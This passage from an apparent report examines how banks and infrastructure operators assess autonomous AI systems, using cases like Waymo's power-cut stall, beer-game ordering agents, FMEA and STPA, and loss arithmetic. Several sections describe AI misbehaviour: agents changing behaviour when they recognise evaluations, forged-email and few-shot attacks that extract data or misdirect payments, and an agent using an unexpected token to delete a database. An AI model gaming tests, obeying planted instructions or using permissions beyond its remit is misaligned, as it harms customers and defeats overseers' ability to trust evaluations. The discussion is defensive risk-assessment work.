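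Investigators could rule out SMART as a cause fairly easily because it only advises people and runs separately from the controllers' main systems. If it had been sending new routes straight to controllers' screens, investigators would have had to find out whether its messages had helped to overload the network. An operator that keeps an AI system separate finds out sooner why something broke, even if the AI wasn't the cause.

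### Driverless taxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and blocked the traffic behind them. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day. But a car would sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go, a step Waymo had added out of caution when its fleet was smaller. During the power cut, so many cars sent requests at once that the answers came late.

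Suppose 600 driverless cars are on the road, and each moving car sends a question to a remote worker every six minutes, then stops until it gets an answer. If 40 workers each need half a minute per answer, they can handle 80 questions a minute, but 600 moving cars would send 100. The backlog would grow until 120 cars were standing still, because the remaining 480 would send exactly 80 questions a minute. With only 20 workers, 360 cars would stand still. Halving the staff would therefore triple the number of stopped cars, which in a real city would also block buses and fire engines.

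Human drivers also handle junctions badly when the traffic lights are out, but each driver acts independently. Waymo's cars all ran the same software and depended on the same group of human helpers, so the power cut was a small case of common exposure. Waymo responded by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively, which means they ask for help less often and humans check slightly fewer of their decisions.

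A stop can also go wrong for a single vehicle. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and braked to a halt. Its software misclassified the collision, so the taxi then began to pull over to the side of the road. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but here it dragged her about 20 feet and made the accident much worse.

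### Trucks, ports and warehouses

Driverless trucks have the same problem on faster roads. Aurora, an American developer, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in spring 2025. Within weeks, the truck's manufacturer asked for a person to sit in the driver's seat again, only to observe. American rules also require the driver of a stopped truck to put warning triangles on the road within ten minutes, which no one can do if the cab is empty. In October 2025 the regulator gave Aurora temporary permission to use flashing lights on the cab instead.

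When goods stop leaving a port or warehouse, it quickly runs out of space. In November 2023, the port operator DP World disconnected its Australian terminals from the internet after detecting an intruder. Cranes could still unload ships, but lorries couldn't collect the containers, and about 30,000 piled up. An operator that shut down a faulty AI system for assigning containers to lorries could face a similar backlog, although the DP World attack had nothing to do with AI.

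Small physical faults can also close a large site. In July 2021, three robots collided at Ocado's automated grocery warehouse in Erith, on the edge of London, and started a fire. The fire damaged less than 1% of the grid the robots run on, but Ocado had to close the site and cancel customers' orders. Staff can usually walk around a damaged aisle in a warehouse where people fetch the goods, but there may be no manual fallback where only robots can reach the shelves.

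### How small changes in demand grow

Freight companies also depend on orders from shops and wholesalers, and an AI system that places those orders can disturb a supply chain even when nothing breaks. Orders tend to vary more than sales, and the variation grows at each step away from the customer. Economists call this the *bullwhip effect*.

Suppose a shop sells 100 boxes a day. Deliveries take two days, and the shop forecasts sales by averaging the last five days. Each day it orders enough to replace what it sold and to keep its stock in line with the forecast. One day it sells 110. The extra ten boxes raise the average by two, and because deliveries take two days, the shop wants four more boxes in stock or on the way, so it orders 114. Five days later, the unusual day drops out of the average, the shop wants four fewer boxes, and it orders 96.

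When customers wanted ten extra boxes once, the wholesaler saw orders rise by 14 and then dip by four. If the wholesaler uses the same method, it orders about 120 boxes at the peak, the distributor above it orders 127, and the factory plans for 138.

In *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain* (2000), Chen, Drezner and colleagues turn this into a formula. If sales vary randomly around a steady level, deliveries take *L* periods and the forecast averages the last *p* periods, the variance of orders divided by the variance of demand is at least:

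1 + 2*L*/*p* + 2*L*²/*p*²

With *L* = 2 and *p* = 5, this is 2.12, so the shop's orders have more than twice the variance of its sales. It is a lower bound because extra safety stock can add variation. The formula assumes that the supplier can always deliver and that the shop can send back what it doesn't need, but neither assumption is quite true.

AI could push this number either way:

| What changes | *L* | *p* | Lower bound |
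|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 5 | 2.12 |
| Orders arrive in half the time | 1 | 5 | 1.48 |
| The forecast follows only the last two days | 2 | 2 | 5.00 |
| Both | 1 | 2 | 2.50 |

An agent that places orders immediately helps by removing some of the delay. But if it reacts strongly to the latest sales, it is in effect using a small *p*, and the last row shows that this can cancel the benefit. A forecast that averages a long history, however, will be slow to reflect a real change in demand.

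Sharing data also helps. In a chain of four companies with *L* = 2 and *p* = 5 at each, the variance of the last company's orders is at least 20 times that of customers' demand if each company sees only its neighbour's orders. If all four see what customers actually buy, the lower bound falls to 9.3 times, so even perfect information about demand doesn't remove the effect.

### AI agents in the beer game

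Researchers often test ordering with the *beer game*, in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide how much to order while seeing little of the others' situation. In the classic version, customers' demand rises from four cases a week to eight and stays there. Sterman (1989) found that the average team's costs were ten times those of a simple benchmark strategy, mostly because players forgot the orders they had already placed.

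AI agents can do much better. In *A Deep Q-Network for the Beer Game* (2022), Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues trained a program by trial and error to play one of the game's four roles. It came close to the best possible result when its partners ordered sensibly, and it clearly beat the standard ordering rule when they ordered the way people do. In *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous* (2025), Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues gave all four roles to language models, and the best arrangement cut costs by up to 67% compared with teams of students.

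Language models vary a lot in how well they order stock, so a company can't assume that one will do well just because another did. In *AIM-Bench* (2025), Zhao and colleagues tested language models on several inventory problems, including the beer game, and found that many had the same biases as human managers, such as the bullwhip effect. One of the remedies they explored was sharing information between the agents.

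The beer game has one product and four players, and it leaves out strikes, storms and orders placed as a joke. Anthropic ran a more realistic test in 2025, when it let its Claude model run a small shop in the company's office, choosing stock and prices. An employee asked for a cube of tungsten, a very heavy metal, and others joined in. Claude bought a large number of metal cubes and offered them for less than it had paid. The shop lost a few hundred dollars at most. But the supplier had no way to know that the orders began as a joke, and an automatic forecast further up the supply chain would have treated them as a surge in demand for tungsten.

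## How do organisations assess an autonomous AI system?

Anthropic could learn how its shopkeeping agent behaved by running it and accepting a loss of a few hundred dollars, but a bank has to identify most of what could go wrong before it lets an agent release payments. The procedure combines two older practices, the resilience planning banks do for their services and the hazard analysis engineers do for dangerous machinery.

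### What the bank has and what depends on it

An assessment begins with an inventory that gives each AI system's purpose, model version, supplier and owner. The owner of the hypothetical payment-repair agent isn't obvious, because the payments department asked for it, the technology department runs it, and an outside company supplies the model. The bank needs one person who is accountable for the agent and can have it switched off at any hour without calling a meeting.

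Inventories go out of date quickly, because agents arrive with software updates and some agents create others to do part of a job. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend that an organisation keep a registry of approved agents, each with its own cryptographic key, and regularly compare the registry with the agents actually running. The organisation's systems should refuse access to any agent that isn't in the registry.

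The bank then maps the agent to its important business services. This agent supports customers' payments, but mapping can also reveal unplanned links. Suppose the bank's fraud-detection system treats an account as safer if the bank has paid it before. If the agent repaired a payment incorrectly and the money went to the wrong account, the next payment to that account would get less scrutiny.

The third step is to record permissions and dependencies. The permissions should cover everything the payment system will accept from the agent, which may be more than the manual lists. For example, the agent isn't supposed to change amounts, but the payment editor may only hide that field without blocking changes to it. The assessor can check by using the agent's credentials to try to change the amount on a test payment. The dependencies include the model, the cloud it runs on, the directory of bank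 codes and the login system. The six agencies warn that some tools load new software packages while running, so a list made on the day of installation may be incomplete.

### Three ways to look for harm

The bank can now look for harmful actions, and different methods find different ones. In a *business impact analysis*, the bank assumes that a service or system has stopped and works out how the harm grows over time. If the payment-repair agent stops at nine on an ordinary Tuesday, few customers will notice before lunch, but on the last Friday of the month, some wages and house purchases will miss their deadlines that afternoon. The bank learns which payments its clerks should repair first and on which days it needs more clerks. But the analysis only covers harm from an agent stopping, so it misses the harm from an agent that keeps running and pays the wrong people.

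*Failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA) goes through the system part by part. The American military set out the procedure in 1949, and carmakers and hospitals still use it. A team lists how each part could fail, then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. Multiplying the three scores gives a *risk priority number*. The scores below are invented:

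| Failure | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model picks a plausible but wrong account | 8 | 4 | 9 | 288 |
| Directory returns an outdated bank code | 6 | 4 | 5 | 120 |
| Release command times out, so the agent pays twice | 7 | 3 | 4 | 84 |
| Customer records are unavailable | 2 | 5 | 2 | 20 |

The wrong-account error ranks first mainly because it is so hard to detect. If the bank reduced its detection score from 9 to 3, the product of the scores would fall to 96 without any improvement in the model.

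Multiplying the scores is rather crude, because they only rank failures and a severity of 8 isn't twice as bad as a 4. A catastrophe scored 10, 1 and 3 gets a total of 30, which is lower than the 32 for a nuisance scored 4, 4 and 2. In 2019, the American and German car industries' joint handbook replaced the multiplication with a table that gives severity the most weight. FMEA also tends to consider one failure at a time, so it can miss accidents in which no part fails.

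*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, looks for those accidents. The analyst names the losses to avoid, then draws a diagram of who or what controls each process and what feedback they get. The next step is to take each command and ask when it would be unsafe. For the agent's command to release a payment, there are four possibilities:

- The agent doesn't release a payment that is ready, and someone's wages arrive late.
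- It releases a payment to an account that belongs to someone else.
- It releases a payment moments before the customer's cancellation reaches the queue.
- It goes on releasing payments after a manager has decided to stop it.

Finally, the analyst asks how each of these could happen. Suppose the agent passes a doubtful payment to a clerk, who phones the customer and saves a half-finished correction during the call. The correction fails the bank's checks, and because every failed payment triggers the agent, it picks up the payment again. It finds a plausible match in the clerk's notes and sends the money before the call ends.

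The queue reported a failed payment, the agent repaired it and the release command released it, each as designed. The danger arose because the agent had no information that a clerk was already dealing with the payment. The bank can remove this danger by locking any payment that a clerk has open. The diagram also shows that the agent receives confirmation that a payment went through, but no information about whether the right person received it.

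The six agencies recommend system-theoretic approaches for analysing agents' security, but the evidence doesn't show that one such approach, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), can replace failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Sulaman and colleagues applied both methods to a car's collision-avoidance system in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2019). The two methods found mostly the same types of hazard, but STPA found more software errors and FMEA found more failures of individual parts. This was one case study of a system without a language model, but it suggests that a bank should use both methods if it has the resources.

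### Turning a named harm into a test

A list of possible harms doesn't show whether a particular AI system would cause any of them. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) counts at least 74 published classifications of AI risks and criticises almost all of them for only listing risks. The authors' firm, Eticas, sells AI audits. Its method tests for a named risk, rates the severity of the result from 0 to 5, and converts that rating into a grade from A to E.

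Eticas uses the leaking of personal data as its worked example. Testers put an email address into the input of an early version of GPT-4 and tried to get the model to reveal it. The model never did so when simply asked, but it did so 51% of the time after seeing one example of a model revealing such an address, and 84% of the time after seeing three. Because the 45% average hides how easily a few examples defeat the safeguard, Eticas grades on the worst result, in this case an E.

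The bank could test its agent in the same way with a forged email announcing a supplier's new account number. The first version would contain only the forged email, the second would add an earlier message that seems to confirm the change, and the third would add three such messages. If the agent resists only the first version, a fraudster who sends supporting messages beforehand could still deceive it.

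The method makes audits easier to compare, but the thresholds for the grades still depend on judgement. Galdon Clavell and colleagues call their thresholds a first pass. The GPT-4 figures come from an existing public benchmark, not from an audit of a client's system.

### Tolerances and severe scenarios

Next, the bank sets impact tolerances. It might allow a customer's payment to be delayed until the end of the next working day. It also needs a limit on errors, such as 100 misdirected payments from a single fault.

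An error limit determines how quickly the bank has to detect a fault. If the agent starts to misread one foreign account format, which 5% of the payments use, about 21 payments an hour will go to the wrong account and the bank will reach its limit in just under five hours. A clerk who checks one randomly chosen new repair every two minutes has a 95% chance of finding a bad one within 59 checks, because 0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 0.05. Those checks take about two hours, by which time about 40 payments will have gone to the wrong account. Three clerks on successive eight-hour shifts could do this, whereas confirming every repair would take 42 people. The calculation assumes that the clerk recognises a bad repair, so the bank should also plant known errors to test this.

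The bank then tests severe but plausible scenarios. In one, the supplier withdraws the model at nine on payday. In another, the agent misdirects payments all morning while every screen shows normal service. A third could combine a forged email with the loss of the login system that clerks need for the fallback. The bank can establish in a tabletop discussion whether anyone has the authority to stop the agent, but it needs a live rehearsal to find out whether the clerks can still do the work. KPMG's survey found that many banks have done little of either.

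### Deciding how much the agent may do alone

An organisation should usually set an agent's level of autonomy separately for each kind of change it makes. The bank could let the agent correct payment references by itself, since a wrong reference rarely sends money to the wrong account. It could release repairs without approval when the payee has used the account before, and require a clerk's approval for any new account. The six agencies recommend giving an agent more independence gradually, as evidence accumulates, and taking some back after failures.

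A *safety case* sets out the reasons for the decision. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain made operators of offshore oil platforms submit them after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988. The bank's top-level claim might be that releasing repairs to known accounts without confirmation will not push the payment service beyond its impact tolerances. Below this would be narrower claims, each with its evidence:

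| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent can't pay a new account | Attempts to do so with the agent's own credentials |
| Staff would notice a faulty format within two hours | Results of planting known errors |
| Clerks can take over on payday | A rehearsal on a payday |

The three methods produce lists of possible harms, but a safety case has to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. A safety case also shows which evidence stops being valid when something changes. If the bank halves the number of clerks, it needs to run a new rehearsal to support the third claim, even if the software hasn't changed.

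A safety case can also be worthless. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. In the official review, Charles Haddon-Cave called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who prepared it had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. A bank whose agent has run smoothly for a year could easily make the same assumption, so it should pay someone outside the project to try to prove the safety case wrong.

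### What supervisors expect

British and European supervisors have binding rules that cover much of this procedure, though the rules weren't written for AI agents. Guidance specific to AI is mostly voluntary, including the 12 practices in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities.

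| Rules or guidance | Main demand | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| UK operational resilience rules | Stay within impact tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios | Yes |
| EU's DORA | Test important systems every year | Yes |
| FSB's 12 practices | Govern AI from purchase to retirement | No |
| US guidance from NIST and the Treasury | Identify, measure and manage AI risks | No |
| Singapore's proposed guidelines for finance | Keep an inventory and rate each AI use | No, but they affect supervision |
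| Singapore's framework for AI agents | Limit what agents can do and keep people accountable | No |

The UK rules took effect in March 2022 and apply to banks, insurers and some other large financial firms. Firms had until March 2025 to show that they could stay within their tolerances. Each firm must keep a written self-assessment that its board approves. The rules apply whether or not a service uses AI, so the bank can't exempt the payment-repair agent by calling it experimental.

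The regulators have also recently advised boards to take responsibility for cyber risk, according to Shepherd's *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience* (2026). A consultation runs until 26 February 2027 on cyber guidance that would clarify existing requirements without adding rules. Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch flaws* (2026) describes a separate set of practices, which are also non-binding.

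DORA is more specific about testing. It requires all but the smallest institutions to test the systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year. Authorities also select larger institutions for *threat-led penetration testing*, in which specialists imitate real attacks on live systems, normally every three years. The testers could send the payment-repair agent a forged supplier email and see whether it pays. Three years is a long gap for an agent, because its vendor may replace the model several times between tests.

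The FSB's practices cover more of an AI system's life. Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on 'sound' AI practices for financial institutions* (2026) sorts the 12 practices in the June draft into three groups. The first covers governance, including board oversight and accountability. The second follows the system's life, covering risk assessment, choice of model, data, explainability, performance and human oversight. The third covers cyber and other technology risks. The final version also has 12 practices and came out in October, according to Lai's *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* (2026).

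The Financial Stability Board (2026) calls its sound practices for AI adoption a "menu" that institutions could apply, which suggests they are optional. However, in *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the law firm Skadden expects them to influence national supervisors. A bank that ignores them breaks no rule but may have to explain why at its next inspection.

American banks have the least specific guidance. In April 2026, the main banking regulators replaced their 15-year-old guidance on model risk, but the new version excludes generative and agentic AI because, they said, the technology was changing too fast. NIST's general framework for AI risk dates from 2023, and in February 2026 the Treasury released a version adapted to finance, with 230 control objectives. Both are voluntary. A bank that lost money through an AI agent could still be held to have breached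 its general duty to operate safely, but it would have had little official guidance on assessing the agent beforehand.

Singapore has addressed agents more directly. Under guidelines that the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed in November 2025, firms would rate each use of AI, including agents, by its impact, its complexity and how far they rely on it. The authority's guidelines aren't law, but it considers how well a firm follows them when judging the firm's risk. In January 2026, another Singaporean agency published a voluntary framework for agents in any industry. The agency advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access from the start and to decide in advance which actions, such as irreversible ones, need a person's approval.

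### The 2027 stress test

The Bank of England will include threats from *frontier AI* (the most capable models) in its 2027 Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the test will examine how individual institutions and the wider sector respond to AI-related disruption and restore services. In the Bank's survey with the FCA, 88% of responding firms expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. In a joint statement, the FCA, the Bank and the Treasury said that these capabilities already exceed a skilled practitioner's.

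The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* describes the programme as exploratory, with systemic firms invited in rotation to take part voluntarily. A bank can't fail this test the way it can fail a capital test. Small banks that rent an agent with their core software will probably have to learn from the published findings. Results from the 2026 test, on the loss of a cloud provider, are due in summer 2027, so the AI results may not appear until 2028.

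The 2027 scenario seems to be mainly about attackers who use AI, rather than mistakes by a bank's own agent. An earlier round, in 2022, came closer to the payment-repair problem. The Bank asked providers and users of a retail payments scheme to model a disruption that affected data integrity. One finding was that firms should prepare both to find another way to make the payment and to reduce the harm, for instance by giving customers credit. These measures would also help customers whose wages an agent had sent to a stranger.

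According to Business Quarter, the authorities will also test their own coordination in an exercise planned for December 2026, which will simulate several simultaneous incidents involving frontier AI. The Bank is updating CBEST, in which regulators and a firm arrange a simulated cyberattack on the firm based on current threats. A bank that wants to know whether a fraudster could hijack its agent may find CBEST more useful than the sector-wide test, because it tests the bank's actual defences.

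### Approved last spring

The bank's approval applies only to the version of the agent it tested, and that version may soon be replaced. The bank should therefore reassess the agent whenever the model, a tool, a permission or the written instructions change, but repeating the whole assessment each time is unrealistic. If an assessment takes six weeks and the supplier updates the model every month, each version will be out of date before the bank approves it.

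For a quicker check, the bank can keep a few thousand old failed payments with known correct answers and have the agent repair them again, in a copy of the system, after every change. If the results get worse, the bank can return to the previous version, as long as the supplier still offers it. Some suppliers let customers stay on a fixed version of a model, but they eventually retire it. This check isn't enough when the agent gets a new permission, because old payments can't show what it might do with a tool it didn't have before.

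Some changes happen gradually, without an update. Reed and colleagues describe *runtime behavioural drift*, in which an agent's behaviour shifts as it accumulates interactions. The payment-repair agent consults past payments, and after a year many of those will be payments it repaired itself. Because no update would trigger a reassessment, the bank also needs to repeat its tests on a schedule.

### Models that recognise a test

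The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may also change their behaviour during an evaluation to get good results. To do so, a model has to recognise that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use. Shown one record of each kind, the best model would have rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. The study did not measure whether models behave differently when they recognise a test, but their ability to recognise one makes a clean result weaker evidence of how an agent will behave in real use.

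The bank can make its tests harder to recognise. An agent could easily spot payments in round amounts from "Test Customer 1". In a *shadow run*, the agent works on the day's real failed payments with its release command disconnected, while clerks repair the same payments as usual. The bank then compares the two sets of repairs. This is expensive because the clerks still do all the work, and an agent could detect the test by checking whether its payment arrived. The bank would still learn far more than it would from made-up payments, even if the model had no tendency to behave better under test, because real errors are messier than invented ones.

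### Taking the supplier's word

A bank that builds an agent on a rented model has to get some of the evidence from its supplier. An independent audit report may confirm that the supplier controlled access to its servers last year, but that isn't evidence that the model can match a payee to an account. Reed and colleagues point out that the supplier may also keep known weaknesses to itself for commercial reasons. The bank can ask for notice of every model change and for the right to test the new version before it goes live. A small bank may not get either, and authorities supervise only some suppliers.

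An organisation's own test results are the best substitute, but they cover only the harms that someone thought to test. Reed and colleagues see this as a basic problem with governing agents in advance, because the usual approach relies on people to foresee risks, and an agent can act in ways nobody foresaw. STPA helps a little by making the analyst consider every command, even those that seem harmless. It wouldn't have helped with PocketOS's deleted database unless the analyst had known about the token in the unrelated file, because analysts can't list permissions they don't know the agent can find.

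## Can the risk be put into numbers?

After testing an agent, a bank still has to decide whether the remaining risk is small enough. For loans it can calculate an expected loss: the probability that the borrower defaults, times the share of the debt the bank won't recover, times the amount owed at the time. Nagaraj and Lee adapt this formula to AI agents:

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

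### An average of £10,000 a day

Suppose one in every 200,000 actions by the invented payment-repair agent is harmful. Each harmful action affects 40 accounts, perhaps because the agent copies a wrong repair to similar payments, and the bank loses £5,000 per account. At 10,000 actions a day, the expected harm is:

10,000 × 1/200,000 × £5,000 × 40 = £10,000 a day

The severity already excludes money the bank recovers. If each payment is £12,500, and the bank notices 75% of the errors in time and recovers the money in 80% of those cases, it recovers 60% overall and loses £5,000 per account. The blast radius should include permissions the agent doesn't normally use, since an attacker may use them. PocketOS created its token to manage web domains, but the token gave access to the whole account.

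The probability of harm grows with the number of actions between checks. If each action has a probability *h* of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful action in *T* actions is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*, or 4.9% a day for this agent. By Nagaraj and Lee's own formula, doubling the number of actions raises this chance to 9.5%, slightly less than double, although they write that it more than doubles.

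The formula also underestimates the harm if the bank multiplies averages of factors that rise together. Suppose that on one day in a hundred, an attack makes harmful actions ten times as likely and lets each one reach ten times as many accounts. The expected harm almost doubles, but multiplying the two daily averages gives a rise of only 19%. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, the true average loss was 2.1 times the figure from multiplying averages. Attacks affected 3% of the simulated sessions but caused 98% of the worst 1%. Because these numbers are illustrative, only the direction of the error applies to real agents.

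### The same average with a £20 million loss

In the next case, the harmful action is 100 times rarer and its reach is 100 times wider. The table assumes that harmful actions occur independently and always cause the same loss.

| | Frequent, small losses | Rare, large losses |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an action is harmful | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 20 million |
| Accounts affected each time | 40 | 4,000 |
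| Cost each time | £200,000 | £20 million |
| Average gap between losses | 20 days | 5½ years |
| Expected harm | £10,000 a day | £10,000 a day |
| Years with no loss | Practically none | 83% |
| Money that covers 999 years in 1,000 | £6.6 million | £40 million |

Both agents cost an average of £3.65 million a year, but the second costs nothing in most years and at least £20 million in about one year in six. If the bank can't afford to lose more than £10 million in a year, only the first agent is acceptable. If the bank limited only expected harm, it would have to accept both or reject both. The second agent also breaks the bank's limit of 100 misdirected payments from a single fault, while the first stays within it.

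A limit on bad outcomes is better than a limit on the average outcome, but the choice of measure still matters. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, the loss exceeded about $17,000 in one session in a hundred, and the average loss in those sessions was about $166,000. A bank that looked only at the $17,000 threshold would badly underestimate how much it could lose.

A limit on probability also has to account for volume. In the same simulation, human review reduced the chance of an irreversible disaster to 0.066% per session, which would still mean about 660 disasters a year in a system that runs a million sessions annually.

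### How many tests does a claim need?

The bank has to estimate the probability of a harmful action from tests. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, the bank needs enough successful trials to reduce that chance to 5%:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

For a rate of 1 in 200,000, this is about 600,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the bank needs about 950,000 in total. The payment-repair agent handles 600,000 payments in 60 days, so a shadow run could supply the trials. But checking the results would occupy 42 people for all 60 days, the same people needed to confirm every repair.

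Smaller tests support much weaker claims. If the agent repairs 3,000 old payments correctly after an update, the bank can claim only that the rate of harmful actions is below 1 in 1,000, which could still mean up to ten a day. The bank has the least evidence about the agent with rare, large losses, which could do the most damage in a single failure. That agent would have to complete 60 million trials without a failure, which is more than 16 years of payments.

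The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the 600,000 payments use 300 account formats, and the agent handles either all the payments in a given format correctly or none of them. The bank has in effect run only 300 tests. Even if new formats are no harder than the old ones, the bank can claim only that the agent's chance of failing on a new format is below 1%.

### Attackers and updates

This arithmetic is valid only if future payments resemble the test payments, and a fraudster has good reason to send something different. Once one forged email works, the fraudster can send it repeatedly, and the agent may fail on close to 100% of those emails even if it handles ordinary payments well.

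Nagaraj and Lee therefore suggest asking how much an attack would cost the attacker instead of how likely it is. They expect a sensible attacker to choose the attack that does the most harm for the money. In their simulation, moderate increases in several factors at once, such as the frequency and reach of attacks, pushed losses to between 1.5 and 2.3 times every limit. A bank could pay testers to attack its agent and record how many hours they need to misdirect a payment. That figure would be more useful than a made-up probability, though it will fall as attackers get better tools.

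Model updates cause a different problem, because the evidence comes from the old version. If the supplier replaces the model every month, each version handles about 300,000 payments. Even a perfect record supports only the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, and the bank never reaches the 600,000 trials it needs for any version. Results from the previous version are still useful evidence if the update was small, but the bank can't easily tell how useful.

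Narayanan and Nagaraj would suspend an agent after every change of model until it passes its tests again, and would allow no exceptions for the two riskiest tiers. For the riskiest agents, they require at least 500 sample runs to record what the agent's normal reasoning looks like, so that monitoring software can detect a change. 500 runs without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below 1 in 167, which for the payment-repair agent could still mean almost 60 harmful actions a day.

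### Can capital stand in for containment?

Banks accept that some borrowers will default. They charge enough interest to cover the average loss and hold *capital*, their shareholders' money, to absorb much larger losses. International rules for credit risk require enough capital to cover losses in 999 years out of 1,000, the same standard as in the last row of the table. A bank might therefore run the agent with rare, large losses and hold £40 million of capital against them.

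Nagaraj and Lee argue that capital can't replace *containment*, their term for controls such as human review, narrow permissions and the ability to reverse an action. Their most important objection is that capital can replace lost money but can't make leaked data secret again. Capital and loan losses are also both measured in money, but an agent can leak data or break the law, and there is no agreed way to value a leaked customer record in pounds. Finally, a pound of capital covers a pound of loss from any source, whereas one control can't substitute for another, so hiring more reviewers doesn't make up for a missing backup.

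The paper also proves that some limits are impossible to meet without prevention. Suppose about 0.6% of the sessions run by a bank's agent end in an irreversible loss of at least $50,000. Those sessions make up about 60% of the worst 1%, so the average loss in the worst 1% is at least about $30,000, however well the bank detects and reverses other harm. If the bank's limit on that average is $2,500, it has to make nearly all of these irreversible actions impossible.

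The proof assumes that human review can't stop the irreversible action, but a clerk who approves a payment before the agent releases it can do that. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the result weakens if review catches some of the errors. With these figures, the clerk would have to catch at least 92% of the errors, whereas the careful clerk in the earlier example caught 80%.

The argument against capital is least convincing for payments. Nagaraj and Lee give an irrevocable payment as an example of harm that a reserve can't undo. The transfer may be final, but the customer mainly wants the money, and the bank can pay it from its own funds. Binance did this for most of what the thieves took. A loan to a bankrupt company can be just as hard to recover, and capital exists to cover such losses. International rules already require banks to hold capital against operational risk.

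A bank can use capital to cover an AI agent's financial losses, provided it knows how much it needs. If rare, large losses occur in 1 in 2 million payments instead of 1 in 20 million, the bank needs about £140 million, not £40 million. A test of 600,000 payments would probably show no such losses in either case. Capital also can't restore a house purchase that a customer missed because the agent sent the payment to the wrong account.

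### What a risk score means

A bank that can't estimate a failure rate can still rank its agents. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj calculate a score from the agent's potential impact (*I*, from 1 to 10), its autonomy (*A*, from 1 to 5 on the scale described earlier) and its tools (*T*):

*R* = 0.6 × *I* × *A* + 0.4 × *T*

Each tool adds between 0.5 points (for reading internal data) and 5 points (for making irreversible changes). The total for tools is capped at 20, so the highest possible score is 38. Agents that score at least 28.5 are in the top tier and get the strictest tests, while those that score below 15.2 are in the lowest tier.

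The payment-repair agent is at step 4 of the autonomy scale. Its five tools score 0.5, 0.5, 1, 2.5 and 5, for a total of 9.5. Even with the maximum impact of 10, its score is 27.8, which puts it in the middle tier. This seems too low for an agent that releases 10,000 payments a day without review.

Four more tools for reading internal data would raise the score to 28.6 and move the agent into the top tier, although they would hardly make the agent more dangerous. Narayanan and Nagaraj say that the number of tools alone can never raise an agent's tier, but their proof shows only that it can't lift an agent out of the lowest tier.

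The scheme also relies heavily on human approval. An agent with the maximum impact scores at most 14 if a person approves every action, which puts it in the lowest tier. That would be reasonable if approval always worked, but the score is the same whether the person has ten minutes or ten seconds to check each payment.

Such a score can help a bank decide which agents to examine first, and it requires every department to answer the same questions. It doesn't measure how much money is at risk. A score of 28 doesn't mean twice the harm of 14, because the scales for impact and autonomy only rank levels. The formula also leaves out how often the agent acts and how often it fails. Narayanan and Nagaraj chose the weights themselves and haven't compared the scores with real losses, so nobody knows whether agents with higher scores cause larger losses.

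Nagaraj co-wrote both papers. In the later one, Nagaraj and Lee argue against reducing an agent's risk to a single number. They set separate limits for financial loss, data exposure and breaches of the rules, then look for the cheapest combination of controls that meets all of them. In their example, that combination blocks about 99% of the irreversible actions outright, even though prevention is the most expensive control per unit. Separate limits avoid weighing leaked data against money, but the method still needs the failure rates that banks don't have.

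### What insurers cover and exclude

Insurers price risks, so their policies are useful evidence of how well anyone can measure this one. Until recently they covered many AI losses without meaning to, because ordinary policies didn't mention AI. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, calls this "silent AI" and compares it to the "silent cyber" cover of twenty years ago. That cover ended when insurers excluded hacking from ordinary policies and sold separate cover for it.

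In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest applies to general liability policies and removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. Two narrower versions each remove part of that cover, according to *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026).

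Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers were among the insurers that asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI damages from general liability policies. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, citing a report by The Information, says the regulators approved more than 80% of these requests. Some insurers, including Berkley, have excluded AI completely from policies that protect directors and professionals.

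The general liability exclusions probably matter more to a warehouse or a water company than to a bank. General liability insurance mainly covers injuries and damaged property, so it would rarely have covered a misdirected payment. Even a water company might keep some of its cover, because the standard exclusion defines generative AI as a system that can create content or responses, which may not include a model that only predicts when a pump will fail.

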